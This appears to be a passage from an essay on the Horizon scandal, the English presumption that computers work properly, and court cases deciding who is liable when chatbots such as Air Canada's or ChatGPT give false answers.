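The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, though he finds it hard to be precise. Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. At least 50 more people were prosecuted but not convicted. Thousands of others lost their contracts or repaid money that had never been missing. The families of 13 people who killed themselves attribute the deaths to Horizon's false shortfalls. Williams could not establish that link but considers it a real possibility.

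Some of the accused pleaded guilty. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to admit false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison. Horizon's figures had helped to produce these pleas, but to an outsider the pleas looked like independent confirmation of the figures.

McCarty, paraphrasing from memory, recalls a radio interview in which a Post Office manager said he had never thought of looking for the fault in Horizon, because computers don't make mistakes. The reasoning McCarty describes confuses the software's records with the facts about the money. The £21,000 in our example correctly shows what the software recorded, but the Post Office needed to know how much money should have been in the safe.

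### The presumption that computers work

Horizon's figures were hard to challenge because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) traces this presumption to the repeal of section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Under that section, anyone who relied on a statement produced by a computer had to show that there was no good reason to think misuse had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had either been operating properly or had a fault that did not affect the statement's contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in an Act of 1999, and the presumption has applied since 2000.

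Courts had long applied the presumption to mechanical instruments such as traffic lights. The Law Commission thought it was becoming impractical to certify every detail of a complex system. It also relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from wrong data that somebody typed in. But if a computer records an £8,000 delivery twice, nobody has typed in wrong data, and the error is not obvious because £21,000 looks as plausible as £13,000.

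Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it. The Post Office then benefited because it no longer had to prove in court that Horizon was working.

The law accepts that computers can err. If a defendant can show that the software may have gone wrong, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But an opinion article in Computer Weekly points out that a defendant is unlikely to have evidence of a fault without access to the system. A postmaster could recount her cash, for example, but had no way to inspect Fujitsu's code.

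The presumption also depends on an ambiguity in "working properly". If a program contains a design fault, the hardware may execute every instruction correctly and still produce a false account. Showing that the computer was working properly in this sense doesn't show that its figures were reliable. In *human error & the infallible computer* (Rae, Lana and McCarty, 2024), McCarty considers the suggestion that the software is to blame and not the computer. He replies that people use "the computer" to mean the whole bundle, and suspects that the Post Office manager did too. A court that relies on an account needs the whole bundle to be reliable.

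Even a very reliable system can be poor evidence of something rare. Suppose 10,000 branches settle their accounts every month, and the software wrongly shows a large shortfall in one account out of every 10,000. It is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but over 120,000 accounts a year it produces 12 false shortfalls. If thefts cause another 12, a large shortfall is as likely to be false as real. Honest mistakes by staff would reduce the likelihood of theft further. A court that hears only that the system nearly always works could easily miss this.

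One might object that the injustice really happened because people concealed what they knew about Horizon, and that no rule of evidence can stop people from misleading a court. The old rule, section 69, was also not very demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working. But section 69 would have made somebody vouch for Horizon in each disputed case, and that person could have faced questions about it.

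In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, which is odd because a breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor's signal.

Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing to Parliament by the law reform charity JUSTICE, discusses an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. A later version, recorded in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have abolished the presumption. Courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was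 reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the postmasters, said he had the impression that the minister meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. He also cited a letter in which she told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and he said that criminal courts in both countries still functioned.

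The withdrawal left the presumption in force and made reform depend on the new rules. The inquiry is also unfinished, and Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the other five volumes of his report would not be ready for some months. In May 2024, Parliament passed a statute quashing convictions based on Horizon. By 30 September 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

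### Rehak on responsibility

Rehak denies that language models make mistakes, but his reason is the opposite of the Post Office manager's. He wants people to doubt what AI systems produce and to hold someone responsible for it. He argues that an agent needs an intention of its own, an internal picture of its situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He thinks AI systems have no meaningful agency, and that calling them agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy them. These organisations have interests and may know the truth, so he concludes that people should bring their claims against them.

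Having an organisation answer for a false output in place of the machine is slightly awkward, because a company has no mind apart from the minds of its people. When its chatbot invents a claim, perhaps nobody who works there has ever considered it. If telling the truth requires a belief, it is unclear whose belief the company would be expressing. Courts have still had to decide who answers for such claims.

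### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia treated the airline as the speaker. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of his ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. According to another page on the website, which the chatbot linked to, the airline did not grant reductions after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

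Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

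This is the kind of case that worries Rehak, because the airline tried to put a machine between itself and its customer. But the tribunal found that the chatbot's answer was inaccurate and that the airline was responsible for it, and it didn't need his premise that the machine cannot make mistakes. The airline was responsible even if nobody there believed the answer or intended Moffatt to believe it. It was therefore a speaker in roughly the sense that commitment accounts of assertion describe, but not in Grice's.

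In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. Walters, who had nothing to do with the suit, sued OpenAI for defamation. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts, because he had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, soon established that the claim was false and never published it. The court also found that Walters had failed to show that OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

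The court assessed OpenAI's conduct, not ChatGPT's, but its decision didn't depend on which of them had spoken. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could make errors, not because a machine can't err. This complicates Rehak's proposal, since an organisation can be the right one to sue and still escape liability by admitting that its system is unreliable. A warning may be a fair defence against a claim by someone who read it, but it seems less fair to someone in Walters's position, who is the subject of the false statement and never agreed to any terms of use.

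A Hamburg court was stricter later in 2025. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted on X that the German campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The court issued an interim order against xAI, holding it answerable for a false statement on the chatbot's own account. The order was not a final judgment, and it concerned a public post, whereas only one journalist had seen the claim about Walters.

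Sometimes the person who repeats an output has to answer for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court rulings that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them after the court raised doubts. By signing the brief, the lawyers had presented its contents as their own claims.

### Employers and makers

None of these decisions required settling whether a machine can err. That question is independent of who is responsible, because an output is an error if it falls short of a standard that applies to it, while responsibility depends on things like who had a duty to take care and who promised what to whom.

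If a station clerk misreads the timetable and tells a passenger the wrong time, she has clearly made a mistake, but the railway may still have to pay for the passenger's taxi. In many legal systems, an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. So we can make the railway answer for what its chatbot tells passengers without denying that the chatbot errs, or even that it is an agent.

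A maker's responsibility also doesn't depend on its device making an error. A bathroom scale may show everyone's weight correctly but have a glass top that shatters. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | An organisation answers | No organisation answers |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | A railway's chatbot gives the wrong time, and a passenger who relied on it misses her train | The chatbot gives the same wrong time to someone who has read a warning, checks the timetable and loses nothing |
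| The output is right | A scale shows the correct weight, but its glass top shatters and cuts the user | A scale shows the correct weight and nobody is hurt |

The inquiry's findings on Horizon belong in the top left cell. Williams writes that the system was "capable of error", but he attributes the harm to the "wholly unacceptable behaviour" of the Post Office, Fujitsu and people who worked for them. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, said that many people had made choices over two decades that harmed others, and that "as an organisation, we let them down". Both men could blame those who had relied on the software without claiming that it was sound.

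Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction in his paper on the false missile alarm, writing in a passage McCarty quotes that "correctness and responsibility don't coincide". He observed that we hope people are responsible because they aren't provably correct. The postmasters needed someone at the Post Office to take their complaints seriously enough to check the figures, and that person could have done so without deciding whether the bugs were Horizon's errors or its programmers'.

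Rehak still has a practical reason to resist calling machines agents. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting for her own purposes, well outside her job. If courts treated chatbots as agents in the same sense, a company might try that defence when its chatbot's output caused a loss. But a court could reject the defence because the company chose to deploy the chatbot and could have supervised it, without deciding whether the chatbot had purposes of its own.
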